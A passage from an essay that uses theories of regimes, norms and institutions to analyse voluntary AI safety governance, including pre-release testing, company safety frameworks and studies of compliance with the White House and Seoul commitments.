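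Most scholars of regimes, though, inferred meaning from what states did. Kratochwil and Ruggie thought this method contradicted the definition, because the same behaviour can have different meanings. They gave the example of Bretton Woods, the postwar monetary system. Scholars disagreed about whether it had collapsed between 1971 and 1973 or had changed in line with its own norms. More data on exchange rates would not have settled the question.

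Kratochwil and Ruggie had a related complaint about game theory. Players in a simple game can communicate only through their moves, whereas governments can talk. AI companies can talk too. Suppose one developer releases an untested model with an apology and a date for the missing tests, and another releases one without a word. Both moves would count as "Skip" in the testing game, but rivals would probably respond to the two developers differently.

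The main historical case is France, which took emergency measures against imports after the unrest of May 1968 and asked its partners in GATT, the postwar trade agreement, for "sympathy and understanding". They gave it both, although Kratochwil and Ruggie believed neither the facts nor GATT law justified the measures. Kratochwil and Ruggie thought the episode showed the regime working, because France accepted that it owed its partners an explanation and they treated its restrictions as an exception to a rule that still applied. Other scholars took it as a sign of cynicism and declining respect for GATT.

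France was a large economy, so its partners may have forgiven it simply to avoid a damaging quarrel. The case would be more convincing if a small country had received the same forgiveness, or if GATT's members had refused a country with a worse excuse. Kratochwil and Ruggie accepted that power can affect these exchanges, but saw this as a reason to study how the two are connected.

They then argued that breaches don't refute a norm. If a stone fell upwards, physicists would have to revise a law of nature, but the law against drunk driving remains valid when people break it, and might remain valid even if half the population did. A norm's validity depends largely on whether the community condemns breaches, excuses them or is indifferent to them.

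A norm can guide behaviour before anyone has formally accepted it. Some scholars dated the Bretton Woods regime from 1958, when European governments took on the obligation to make their currencies fully convertible for current transactions such as trade. Kratochwil and Ruggie replied that the regime's norms had been guiding those governments towards convertibility for years. They didn't prove this, since the governments may have had their own reasons to want convertible currencies. But if they were right, a norm of testing AI models could exist even though most testing is voluntary.

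This makes it hard to say when a norm no longer exists, which was Haggard and Simmons's worry about loosely described norms. Kratochwil and Ruggie did accept that behaviour is enough to settle the matter when violations are widespread, persistent and unexcused. Anyone monitoring the AI safety regime should therefore check whether companies still explain their violations.

OpenAI defended itself in February 2026 when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused it of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required against the model itself going rogue. The charge was serious because California law requires developers to follow the frameworks they publish. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI said the group had misread the framework, but also called the wording "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify its intent in the model's safety report.

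By Kratochwil and Ruggie's standards, this exchange is evidence that the norm was still in force, because OpenAI argued about what its rule required and did not claim to be free to ignore it. But unlike France, which had to ask other governments for understanding, OpenAI wrote the rule, interpreted it and found itself in compliance. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that some experts were again questioning whether the company had properly put this kind of safeguard in place.

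### Two laboratories hold back a model

Suppose Lab A and Lab B have each finished a model and decided not to release it. Lab A thinks its safeguards are inadequate and that it has an obligation to everyone else to wait. Lab B has found that its model is so expensive to run that selling it would lose the lab $20 million a month. An observer who looks only at the labs' conduct will see no difference between them.

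Then a rival launches a similar product, customers start to leave, and withholding its model costs each lab $100 million a month. Lab B releases its model at once. Lab A keeps waiting, and the observer can now tell them apart. Someone who holds the expectations view can say that Lab A had different preferences all along, but that explanation wouldn't have helped anyone predict which lab would release.

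Lab A might also give in if waiting cost a billion dollars a month, and both models would then be on sale. But only Lab A would have to explain why it had broken its commitment, and its rivals would have to decide whether to accept the explanation. Lab B never thought it was under an obligation, so nobody could demand an explanation from it.

A company with Lab B's motives has reason to talk like Lab A. Kratochwil and Ruggie advise treating such statements as carefully as any other evidence. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI says it held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. The company has also said that a later pause in training put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it didn't know whether other labs had comparable standards. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026),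 which relays a report by TechCrunch, links that pause to a series of security incidents. Accepting the disadvantage is some evidence that OpenAI felt obliged to pause, but a company that has just had several incidents might also accept a large disadvantage to protect its reputation.

The same report shows how much companies care about how others interpret their delays. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, postponed the initial training of new advanced models by six weeks and said the decision had nothing to do with any safety incidents. Outsiders cannot tell from a delay alone whether it reflects foresight or a response to failure, and Anthropic evidently wanted them to know which it was.

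### Judgements that no document captures

If members have to keep deciding what things count as, a written policy can't settle every question. Gillian Hadfield, an economist who taught law for decades, argues this about human groups in general in *Alignment is social* (2025), where she claims that groups live by shared judgements about what is acceptable. She mainly argues against the idea that developers can make an AI system behave well by collecting individual people's preferences and training the system on them. She objects similarly to training it on a document of principles, and that objection applies equally to a company's safety policy.

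She starts from the division of labour. One person can collect water while another collects berries only if each is confident of getting a share of what the other brings back. This requires rules, and new situations keep coming up that the rules don't cover. Early groups settled such cases by talking around a fire, and later ones turned to elders and eventually to courts. A constitution has to use general phrases such as "due process" to last, so it needs judges, rules of evidence and a way for nine judges to resolve a disagreement. The judgements also change, as they did about wearing masks during the Covid pandemic, so a document records at best what people thought when they wrote it.

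OpenAI's framework fits this description well. Its definition of Critical refers to "many" hardened systems without giving a number, and the company warns that its examples of safeguards are not a definitive checklist. The Safety Advisory Group has to fill these gaps, much as a court would. But its decisions apply only to OpenAI, and another company could reach a different conclusion from the same evidence without breaking any rule. On Hadfield's account, the AI safety regime has many constitutions but no common court to interpret them.

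Hadfield offers more argument than evidence for these claims. Her laboratory was studying whether AI agents that join a simulated group learn its rules better if they pay attention to whom the others punish, but the answer wouldn't tell us much about companies.

She also describes reasoning about norms as an attempt to predict how a group will classify an act. This makes her view sound like the expectations view, except that people predict classifications. Hindriks and Guala explicitly argue for this kind of reduction. They think a rule of the form "X counts as Y" can always be replaced by a rule about what to do when X happens. Instead of saying that certain results count as Critical, OpenAI could say that a model with those results needs stronger safeguards during development, and it would lose only a convenient name.

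This seems right for settled cases but less convincing for new ones. If each member of the Safety Advisory Group asked only what the other members would decide, none would have anything to go on, because the others would be asking the same question. Someone has to ask what "hardened" means, say whether this browser qualifies, and give reasons that the others can assess. An outsider trying to predict the result has to think about those reasons or about how the group has reasoned before.

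### One word, several meanings

People can share a word without sharing its meaning. Suppose a developer, a government tester and a bank all sign a statement that advanced models should be "safe". The developer means that its safeguards make severe harm sufficiently unlikely. OpenAI's framework, for example, defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, though the company has other protections against smaller harms. The tester means that it found no way around the safeguards in the time it had. The bank means that nobody will use the model to steal from it.

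If a criminal then uses the model to steal $50 million from the bank, the bank will think the others have broken the agreement. The developer and the tester can sincerely reply that they kept it. On the shared-meanings view, the three had less of an institution than their joint statement suggested, and nobody could have discovered this by reading the statement.

"Pause" is a real example of the problem. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, presented the August slowdown as keeping a promise to act if capabilities outran safety. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic had said the Friday before that its most capable models would not require a pause if the safeguards in its 186-page report were followed. A campaigner who wants all training of advanced models to stop might say even OpenAI had not paused, since it stopped only some of its training and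 moved to smaller-scale work after two weeks.

Ordinary vagueness is less of a threat than the disagreement between the bank and the developer about what they were trying to prevent. One person might think "many" hardened systems means five and another that it means fifty, but they will agree that a model that can break into one old phone falls short and that one that can break into every major browser and operating system qualifies. They disagree only about the cases in between.

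Kratochwil and Ruggie replied that regimes can survive a good deal of ambiguity, even about their aims. GATT contained two conflicting lines of thought from the beginning. One held that freer trade is good for welfare and peace, which led to a norm against discrimination and then to negotiated tariff cuts. The other held that governments are responsible for stabilising their own economies, which led to provisions that let them protect their balance of payments and sometimes their producers. Governments weighted the two differently, and over time this doesn't seem to have bothered them much. Kratochwil and Ruggie pointed out that the United States Constitution is not very coherent either, though it is very robust. They thought a regime's strength depends on whether its members can still justify their differing practices by principles that the others recognise.

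OpenAI's framework has a similar tension. Most of it requires the company to have safeguards in place because of the danger of severe harm. But another clause allows OpenAI to adjust its safeguards if it can confirm that a rival has released a High or Critical model without comparable ones. The adjustment must not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and OpenAI must acknowledge it publicly and remain more protective than the rival. Readers could disagree about whether this clause is a sensible exception or permission to race.

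GATT's members could tolerate such a conflict partly because they had agreed procedures for supervising one another's use of the exceptions, and a government that went too far could lift its restrictions later. AI developers have no comparable forum where one company can ask the others for understanding. If OpenAI ever used the clause, the companies would have to argue about what it meant when both models were already on sale.

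## The institution as what people actually do

On both accounts so far, an institution depends on what its members think. In *A Behavioral Theory of Social Institutions*, the philosopher Megan Henricks Stotts (2026) argues that an institution consists of people and what they do. Their beliefs and intentions usually help explain their actions, but she doesn't count these as part of the institution. She thinks that even machines without consciousness could have one. She counts objects such as a courthouse or an official game ball as an institution's tools.

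By "institution" she means a structured body such as the Catholic Church, the Colombian government or Major League Baseball. She sets norms and laws aside, which limits how far her theory applies to regimes, since Krasner's definition of a regime includes norms and rules. The theory fits pre-release testing, where developers and evaluators have distinct jobs, better than it fits the norm that a developer should not be the only judge of its own model.

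### Watchdog and Disputed Government

Stotts describes a case she calls Watchdog, in which serious injuries are common in a professional sports league. The league's leaders publicly announce that certain physicians now form a watchdog body, and that one of them will attend each game and stop play whenever a serious injury looks likely. Nobody then assigns a physician to any game, and play never stops, but the leaders and spectators assume that the physicians are at work. Stotts thinks the league has failed to create an institution at all, and she uses the case to argue against the claim that shared belief is enough to make an institution exist.

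Disputed Government is about a stable country that has neglected civic education, so its citizens disagree about how its elections work. After a contentious vote, half of them sincerely believe that Candidate A won and half that Candidate B did. Under the country's longstanding procedure the winner is A, who then does the leader's job. The government runs smoothly even though half the population regards it as a sham. This counts against the claim that participants have to agree about what their institution is.

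She adds a third case, Racist Courts, to show that people can agree about an institution and be wrong. In it, most judges and lawyers in a court system believe the courts promote justice, but the courts imprison members of one racialised group far out of proportion to their numbers.

### Three conditions

The courts and the government have something that the watchdog lacks, namely behaviour that clusters into roles. A professor sets and marks essays, students write them, and each leaves the other's work alone. But this can't be the whole story. The neighbours who keep visiting a witty woman called Juana have a role in this thin sense, as do the ants in a colony, and neither group is an institution. Stotts therefore requires three more things:

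- Everyone in a role copies some of their behaviour from what people in that role did before.
- At least one role has been vacated and passed on.
- The roles together promote some result, each helping the others to do so, and a different arrangement of roles would have been equally accessible and promoted the same result.

Copying needn't be deliberate. Someone who flips pancakes the way their father did is copying him even if they never notice.

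She defends each condition with a case that meets the other two but isn't an institution. Without the copying condition, unconnected groups that happened to play bocce on the same stretch of beach, one after another, would form an institution. Without the alternatives condition, so would ants that learned to forage from older ants, even though they would otherwise die. Without the succession condition, castaways who chose a leader and a judge and then all died in office would have founded one. She admits that the succession condition may be the most controversial. It implies that a new testing office is not yet an institution if none of its first staff have been replaced, which seems too strict.

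The third condition resembles the requirement that mutual testing failed in Lewis's account of convention, but it is easier to meet because it allows the alternative to be much worse. Stotts would require only that governments and developers could as easily have set up something else with the same result, such as testing by insurers.

Pre-release testing probably meets all three conditions. AISI's testers have tested successive models on simulated networks, presumably learning from their earlier tests. The American office has continued testing after losing staff such as Reich, so at least one role has probably passed to someone new. Governments could also have organised the work differently.

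An institution can promote a result that nobody intended. Stotts counts pollution among the results of both the Catholic Church and the American Philosophical Association. If testing did little to keep dangerous models off the market and mainly made companies look trustworthy, then making them look trustworthy would be part of what the institution is, whatever the testers believed. This is plausible, since Reich thinks credibility is one benefit companies get from outside tests.

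Job titles don't determine which roles exist either. A company that appointed a chief risk officer without changing anyone's duties would not have created a new role.

### Replies from defenders of shared belief

Frank Hindriks, who co-wrote the rules-in-equilibrium account, has claimed that an institution can exist without being instantiated, meaning that nobody is currently carrying it out. His example is the papacy, which still exists between one pope's death and the next pope's election. If he is right, the watchdog might already exist even though no physician has turned up yet. Stotts answers that during an interregnum one role is temporarily empty and the rest of the institution carries on, whereas no part of the watchdog has ever operated. She concedes that Watchdog is probably her most controversial case and invites unconvinced readers to rely on the other two.

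Her answer seems right about the papacy. America's testing office had no permanent head in November 2026, but it still had a staff, and nobody would say it had ceased to exist. An office with a head but no testers would be much more like the watchdog.

Defenders of the expectations view can also deny that Watchdog is a case of shared expectations. The spectators expect physicians at the games, but the physicians presumably know that nobody has sent them to one. The watchdog depends most on the physicians, and they don't expect to act. Hindriks and Guala would agree with Stotts about the case, because a rule that nobody follows is not in equilibrium. Lewis made conformity the first part of his definition of a convention. Stotts acknowledges that Guala and some other opponents care about what actually happens in institutions. Watchdog is therefore a bigger problem for philosophers who think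 collective acceptance alone creates an institution.

Suppose one of the physicians went to a game on her own initiative and ordered the players off the field. They would probably obey her, because they believe in the watchdog, and they would ignore any other doctor in the crowd. The announcement has given the physicians a status in Searle's sense, even if nobody ever uses it. This doesn't prove that the watchdog exists, but it suggests that shared belief has created something that the behavioural theory leaves out until somebody acts.

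The expectations view also explains Disputed Government well. The citizens disagree about who won, but they presumably agree about what will happen next. B's supporters expect the police, the tax office and the banks to treat A's signature as valid. If half the police expected their colleagues to take orders from B, the government would hardly run smoothly. The case is harder for the shared-meanings view, because the citizens disagree about what counts as winning. Its defenders could cite Searle's point that people can accept an arrangement grudgingly.

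Stotts would say that such expectations cause the behaviour but are not part of the institution. The two sides then agree about nearly everything that happens in the country but disagree about which part of it to call the institution. This disagreement matters less to someone trying to keep a testing programme running, because officials who stopped expecting developers to cooperate would probably soon stop preparing tests.

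Racist Courts is the easiest of the three cases to answer. The philosopher Amie Thomasson points out that a recession can happen without anyone having beliefs about recessions, but only if people accept money and trade. Similarly, the courts' racism could follow from roles that people accept, without anyone accepting the racism. Stotts agrees that this reply works for the courts, but she thinks it fails for Watchdog, where the supposed institution doesn't follow from what people accept, and for Disputed Government, where people disagree about the electoral process itself.

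Her theory is weakest at explaining breaches. Suppose evaluators stopped testing whether models help with biological weapons, and their successors copied them. The evaluators' role would have changed, but nothing in the three conditions makes this a failure. She also leaves open whether institutions inherently include any norms. We need to appeal to the members' expectations, or their understanding of what a test is for, to explain why anyone would be entitled to complain.

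### When rules and practice come apart

In 1977 the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations adopt many of their formal structures because society regards them as proper, even where those structures get in the way of the work. Many organisations cope by decoupling, or leaving a gap between the formal rules and what people actually do. This lets them look legitimate and still do their work.

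Krasner (2001), in *Rethinking the sovereign state model*, described the gap between the rules states recognise and what they do as organised hypocrisy. Rulers understand the rule that outsiders have no authority inside a sovereign state, but they often break it. He finds violations of the sovereign state model in every major peace treaty from Westphalia in 1648 to Dayton in the 1990s. Some happen because norms conflict, as non-intervention does with human rights, and others because power and interest usually prevail over norms. Leaders also have to appeal to several constituencies at once. Krasner still thinks the model is an excellent starting point, because much of what states do is consistent with it.

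AI companies have several constituencies too. A safety policy might reassure regulators and staff, while the release schedule is meant to satisfy investors. A company that runs half the tests in its published policy has decoupled the policy from its practice, but it still does some of what the policy describes. If it runs none of them, it is in the same position as the sports league.

People can follow a safety rule without ever having to stop anything. If physicians attended all 200 games in a season and never saw a reason to stop one, they would still have been doing their job. Likewise, a company that has promised to halt development of a model that is too dangerous may have kept its promise even if it has never halted anything. That depends on whether anyone was testing the models and had the authority to stop work on them.

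### The White House commitments

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined them in 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to have people attack their models to find flaws before release, to share information about risks, and to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. The White House did not set up a way to monitor whether the companies kept their promises.

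Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. They looked for evidence only in documents that each company had released itself by the end of 2024, ignoring leaks and press reports. Two team members independently scored all 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on 363, or about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

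The average score was 53%, ranging from 83% for OpenAI to 13% for Apple. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, and the eight that signed two months later averaged 45%. Most of these scores look like partial compliance. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights, and the average in that category was 17%. The results section gives 22.9%, which doesn't fit the scores reported for individual companies.

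The closest parallel to Watchdog is in information sharing. All 16 companies got a point for belonging to an information-sharing forum, because they had joined a consortium set up under the US AI Safety Institute. Only seven got the point for belonging to a forum that shared information about risks, mostly through an industry association called the Frontier Model Forum. For the other nine, the scorers could confirm that they had joined a forum but not that it had shared anything about risks. Wang and colleagues found no evidence that companies gave the government non-public information through the consortium. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with the government, because they had separate agreements that let the institute test their models.

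A company can get a high score even if the commitment didn't change what it does. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images, in many cases because they made no models that produced any. Every company reported what its models could do, but these reports also serve as advertising. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report afterwards what they did to meet each commitment, which would help to show whether the commitment made a difference.

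### The Seoul commitments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed a second set of promises, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The number of signatories later rose to 20. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*, they promised not to develop or deploy systems whose risks they couldn't sufficiently mitigate. They also promised to publish a safety framework with thresholds for intolerable risk, a promise outsiders can check much more easily.

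The deadline was February 2025. The Midas Project, the watchdog group that later accused OpenAI of breaching its framework, graded 16 signatories then. It gave none more than a B− and failed six, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short*. By December 2025, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by the testing nonprofit METR, included 12 published policies. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), eight of the 20 signatories had not published one, including all three Chinese companies.

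These eight companies look more like the sports league than any company in the White House study does, because they announced a framework that no outsider has seen. They may still have done some work, though.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) credits one of them, the Chinese developer Z.ai, with some meaningful arrangements for responding to incidents and for limiting dangers from models used internally. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology, assessed nine companies on 37 indicators. It used evidence up to 3 June 2026, including survey answers from five of the companies, and seven outside experts gave the grades. No company got more than a C+ overall. Of the seven companies that had signed the Seoul commitments, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published frameworks, while Z.ai and the French company Mistral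 had not. The index lists the frameworks of Anthropic and Meta as substantially implemented and the other three as in progress, though Anthropic's rating rests on the company's own survey answer.

The reviewers' comments on xAI resemble Watchdog in one important respect. They found that the company had thresholds but no procedure connecting a breach to the decision to release a model, so someone might notice a breach, but nobody had the job of stopping the release. OpenAI complied in part. Its external testing was strong, but it said that outside testers had finished only after a period of broad internal use, so the tests could not protect anyone during that period.

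Publishing a framework doesn't commit a company to much if the text is vague. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the 12 published frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ran from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. They measure what companies promise in the documents, so a company's conduct could be better or worse. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" about serious steps like pausing development. A company that has promised only that it may consider a pause can hardly break that promise, so a study of compliance would find no gap between its rules and its practice.

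The Future of Life Institute also reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presented this as a sign that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a durable replacement. On the behavioural view, whether companies actually hold models back matters more than what they pledge. OpenAI's slowdown over Astra came two months after the index's evidence cutoff. OpenAI had weakened its written commitment but, at least for a while, acted more cautiously, though the Hugging Face break-in may explain this caution just as well as the company's framework does.

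A declaration that nobody enforces can be worse than none. The philosopher Luciano Floridi argues in *Normative Inflation and the Crying Wolf Effect* that such declarations make people feel protected and so reduce the political pressure for real regulation, an effect he calls the governance illusion. The league's spectators would presumably demand physicians if they knew there were none. Floridi thinks most international declarations on AI, including Seoul's, substitute for binding rules rather than prepare the way for them.

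The companies' frameworks are a partial exception. According to Stelling and colleagues, California now requires large developers to publish such frameworks and can fine them up to $1 million for violating their own, and the European Union's code of practice for AI models also relies on them. Floridi accepts that it would count against his view if declarations were shown to make binding agreements more likely. Although California's law is not an international agreement, it is more than a substitute for one.

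### Counting only what companies publish

All these studies depend heavily on public evidence. A zero from Wang and colleagues means only that they didn't find enough of it, and most of the White House commitments didn't oblige companies to publish anything. Suppose one company does 24 of the 30 things Wang and colleagues looked for but publishes evidence for 15, and another does 15 and publishes evidence for them all. Both would score 50%. The actual average score was 53%, so even if everything the companies published was true, the average for what they really did could be anywhere from 53% to 100%.

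This affects some findings much more than others. A company has good reasons to keep quiet about how it protects its model weights, so the 17% average is weak evidence of how safe they are. The average for rewarding outsiders who report flaws was also low, at 34%, and is harder to excuse, because a reward can't attract reports if nobody has heard of it. The failure to publish a framework after Seoul is the most secure finding, because the companies had promised to publish one.

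Public evidence can also make companies look better than they are. Wang and colleagues relied on the companies' own documents, and the Future of Life Institute says it has to assume official reports are truthful. Under the same approach, the sports league's announcement would probably have earned it a point for having physicians at the games. Such a study could rate a company that lied consistently about its tests above an honest company that published little.

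Somebody has to go to the games, or at least talk to the physicians, to find out whether there is a real Watchdog. Government testers do something like this when they run a model themselves, and AISI's published results are better evidence that testing takes place than any company's policy. But the results don't show that the testers can stop a release.

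## Who has to share the expectations

A chief executive may expect outside testers to examine every new model, while the engineers who prepare the models expect nobody to mind if one slips through. Whether such a company shares the regime's expectations depends on whom we ask. "Member" here means a person or body whose expectations and conduct the regime depends on. We can look for members by asking whose change of mind would change what happens:

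| Group | What it has to expect | What it might do otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' leaders | Rivals will test too, and would object to a company that didn't | Release models early |
| Developers' staff | Managers will support them if they stop a job | Let alarms pass |
| Evaluators | Developers will keep sending models and will act on the results | Stop preparing new tests |
| Officials | Voluntary testing will continue and ministers will back it | Turn to legislation or other work |
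| Investors | A delay for safety reasons is normal | Press for release or take their money elsewhere |
| Customers and the public | Someone competent has examined the model | Stop trusting the industry |

Investors and customers have no role in pre-release testing, but they affect how much a developer gains from it. In the original testing game, developers who both test get 3 each, partly because customers trust the industry. If customers stopped caring about tests and the 3 fell to 1.5, skipping would always be better, because it yields 2. Customers who don't know what a capability threshold is could therefore still cause developers to stop testing.

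Some of the people who have to share the expectations are outside the organisation that has the rules. *Institutional Theories of Organization* (Zucker, 1987), a review of sociological research, gives the example of a college that wants to replace grades with written comments. The college can't do this alone, because graduate schools would have to agree to use the comments to choose applicants. Similarly, a developer that wanted to stop reporting its scores on a common benchmark would need customers and evaluators to accept other evidence.

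### Officials and everyone else

In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued that a legal system exists if people generally obey its laws and its officials accept the rules that determine what counts as law, how to change it and how to settle disputes. He called the most basic of these the rule of recognition. In Britain, this rule is roughly that whatever Parliament enacts is law.

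Accepting a rule is more demanding than obeying it. A driver who slows down only because he has seen a police car obeys the speed limit without accepting it. A judge who accepts the rule of recognition treats it as a standard for all judges and criticises colleagues who depart from it. Hart thought that private citizens could obey for any reason, including fear, and still have a legal system, though he warned that they might be like sheep on their way to the slaughterhouse.

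In AI safety, the people closest to officials are those who decide whether a model has crossed a threshold and what to do if it has. At OpenAI, they include the Safety Advisory Group, senior leadership and a committee of the board. If Hart's answer carries over, testing can survive an engineer who runs the biology tests but thinks they are a waste of time, but not a committee whose members all regard the thresholds as obstacles to get around, even if every engineer believes in the thresholds.

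This probably underestimates how much the engineers' acceptance matters. A state can manage without the goodwill of most of its millions of citizens, but a developer's safety staff are few and hard to replace, and they may be the only people who know whether a test worked properly. If they merely obeyed, they would have little reason to report a flaw in a test that the committee wanted the model to pass. Acceptance therefore has to reach further down in a company than it does in a state.

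Company leaders don't fit Hart's division either, because they are both officials and subjects. OpenAI's leaders decide whether their own model is Critical and then bear the consequences, as if a driver were judging his own speeding case. If they don't accept the framework, hardly anyone above them can make them obey it. California's fines add some outside pressure to obey, which makes these leaders a little more like ordinary citizens.

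Hart also assumed that the officials of a legal system share a rule of recognition. He thought international law in his day had none and was a set of separate rules that states accepted one by one. The AI safety regime looks much the same, since it has no common court either. Without common officials to accept rules on everyone's behalf, each rule needs wide support among the companies it applies to. Five developers may therefore need more agreement among themselves than five million drivers do, because the drivers have a court.

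### How many developers are enough

In Bicchieri's account of norms, people can differ on how many others must follow a norm for them to follow it too. The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in 1978, using the example of a riot, that such differences can affect the outcome more than the average person's attitude does.

Suppose that five developers, A to E, each decide whether to test a model by looking at how many of the others tested their last one. A always tests. B tests if at least one other developer did, C if two did, D if three did and E if all four did. If nobody is testing at first, A starts, B follows, and eventually all five test. But if B also waits for two others, only A ever tests, even though only B's attitude has changed.

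Given the same numbers, the regime depends most on A, which tests regardless of what the others do, and least on E, which tests only if all the others do. If all five original developers are testing and E quits, D still sees three others testing, so the remaining four carry on. If A quits instead, E sees only three others testing and stops. D then sees two and stops, C sees one and stops, and B is left alone and stops as well.

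Real developers don't give all their rivals equal weight, and a small company may care only about what the market leader does. But the example is a reason to look at the order of events. Four large developers had weakened or dropped their pledges to pause by mid-2026. If the first to do so had been the company the others relied on to keep its pledge, its decision could have mattered more than the other three decisions combined.

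### Replacing a group one member at a time

Even if the right people share an expectation today, they will eventually leave. To test whether newcomers adopt a group's expectations, psychologists have replaced the group's members one after another. They used an illusion in which a stationary point of light in a dark room appears to move. There is no correct answer about how far it moved, so people rely on each other's estimates.

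In 1961 Robert Jacobs and Donald Campbell planted collaborators in such groups to give exaggerated estimates. MacNeil and Sherif describe the design in *Norm change over subject generations as a function of arbitrariness*. In the version with the most plants, three of them sat with one real participant and said the light had moved 15 or 16 inches. People without plants in the room said about 4 inches. After each round of estimates, called a generation, a newcomer replaced one plant, so the fourth generation had none. The exaggeration outlasted the plants by several generations but declined sharply, because each newcomer guessed a little lower than the people already there. Jacobs and Campbell concluded that social influence alone couldn't sustain an arbitrary tradition, and that lasting traditions must have some value of their own.

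MacNeil and Sherif thought that the planted norm had simply been too strange. In their own version, published in 1976, groups of four male high school students each called out 30 estimates per generation. Groups without plants mostly gave answers between 2 and 8 inches. The plants in other groups gave answers between 9 and 15 inches or between 15 and 21. The experimenters removed the plants over three generations and then continued for eight more. The table gives the percentage of all estimates that were still within the planted range:

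| Generation without plants | Planted range 9–15 inches | Planted range 15–21 inches |
|---|---:|---:|
| First | 91% | 63% |
| Second | 83% | 28% |
| Fourth | 72% | 5% |
| Sixth | 37% | 1% |
| Eighth | 27% | 2% |

The fourth row is the most interesting because nobody in the room by then had ever heard a plant, assuming the longest-serving student left each time. In the moderate groups, 72% of the estimates still fell in a range that the students had learned only from other real participants. An expectation can evidently outlast everyone who first held it. But it faded in these groups too, and MacNeil and Sherif had only two groups for each condition. Their explanation of the earlier result is also uncertain. They blamed both the narrowness of its one-inch range and that range's distance from the natural estimates, but their own two planted ranges were equally wide, so they never tested the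 effect of width separately.

Karl Weick and David Gilfillan found a norm that didn't fade. In their 1971 experiment, which MacNeil and Sherif also describe, the members of each three-person group chose numbers that had to add up to a target, without communicating. The experimenters taught each group either an easy procedure or a complicated one, and gave every newcomer the same instructions. Groups taught a complicated procedure abandoned it by the fourth generation, while those taught an easy one kept it for all 11 generations, although other procedures would have been just as easy.

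Rules in AI safety could differ in the same way. A standard format for reporting test results is arbitrary but is little trouble to anyone, so new staff have little reason to change it. A long delay before release is more like the complicated procedure. Suppose a company tests for six weeks but would test for one if it thought only of its own interests, and each new head of testing closes a fifth of the remaining gap. The second head tests for five weeks, and the sixth for about 2.6. No single change is dramatic, so each head could say that they left testing much as they found it.

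None of these participants had much at stake, though, since they were guessing about a light or playing a number game. The light experiments mainly concern what Bicchieri calls empirical expectations, because the students heard what others said but had no particular reason to think that anyone would condemn a different answer. MacNeil and Sherif accept that people may hold on to political and religious attitudes for generations, even when these have become harmful. A regime whose members care strongly about its purpose might therefore last much longer than a habit of exaggerating how far a light moves.

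Norms backed by authority can also disappear quickly. MacNeil and Sherif recall that American soldiers used to address officers in the third person, as in "Does the lieutenant want his coffee now?" Old soldiers taught this to the first conscripts of the Second World War with some success, but a year into the war only a few old-timers still did it. MacNeil and Sherif attribute this to the huge influx of newcomers, the conscripts' better chances of becoming officers, and the lack of any such custom in civilian life. A developer that doubled its staff in a year would also have a large influx of newcomers, and if it hired them from companies that didn't test, they would perhaps arrive without a custom of testing.

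### A personal guess or an official reading

Newcomers may adopt an estimate more readily if it comes from someone who holds an office. The sociologist Lynne Zucker tested this with the moving-light illusion in *The Role of Institutionalization in Cultural Persistence* (1977). In one condition, the participants' influence on each other was purely personal. In another, she told them they were working in an organisation. In a third, she also gave the more experienced person the title Light Operator, which did not make that person any better at judging the light.

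Zucker measured how uniformly people passed on the estimates to newcomers, how well they maintained them and how strongly they resisted a later attempt to change them. All three increased with the degree of institutionalisation and were greatest when the estimates came from someone who held an office. This suggests that Jacobs and Campbell's norm may have faded partly because it was only a few strangers' opinion. If so, developers don't have to learn to trust each new director of the American testing office, provided they still respect the position.

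However, participants may have thought that a Light Operator knew more about the light. Zucker's 1987 review lists a difference in information as a competing explanation for findings of this kind. The two explanations predict different outcomes when a testing office loses its experts. Developers who defer to the office as such may go on accepting its findings for a while, but those who defer because they think its staff know more will stop as soon as they notice that the experts have gone.

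Later members may not need the beliefs that led earlier ones to set up an institution. Zucker reports research on civil service reform in American cities. A city's size and share of foreign-born residents helped predict whether it adopted the reform between 1885 and 1914, but not between 1915 and 1934. She interprets this to mean that earlier cities adopted the reform to solve a problem, while later ones adopted it because modern cities were supposed to have it. Something researchers didn't measure could also explain the later adoptions. But if she is right, a new AI company might publish a safety policy because serious companies have one, even if its founders never worried much about dangerous models.

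That would add a member to the regime, but not necessarily another company that tests properly. The later signatories of the White House commitments scored lower on average, though they may also have had fewer resources.

The regime can also take in members whom another institution has already trained. Zucker describes a study which found that law firms relied less on formal reviews and training programmes when more of their new lawyers came from the same law school as the older ones. If Reich is right that AI research has much weaker professional norms than law or medicine, AI safety can rely less on such prior training, and developers and testing offices would have to teach newcomers more of what they are supposed to expect.

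### Language models that agree on a name

AI systems already do some of the regime's work, such as attacking a new model to find its weaknesses or monitoring what it does. If groups of them can also develop expectations about each other, the regime's members may have to include them.

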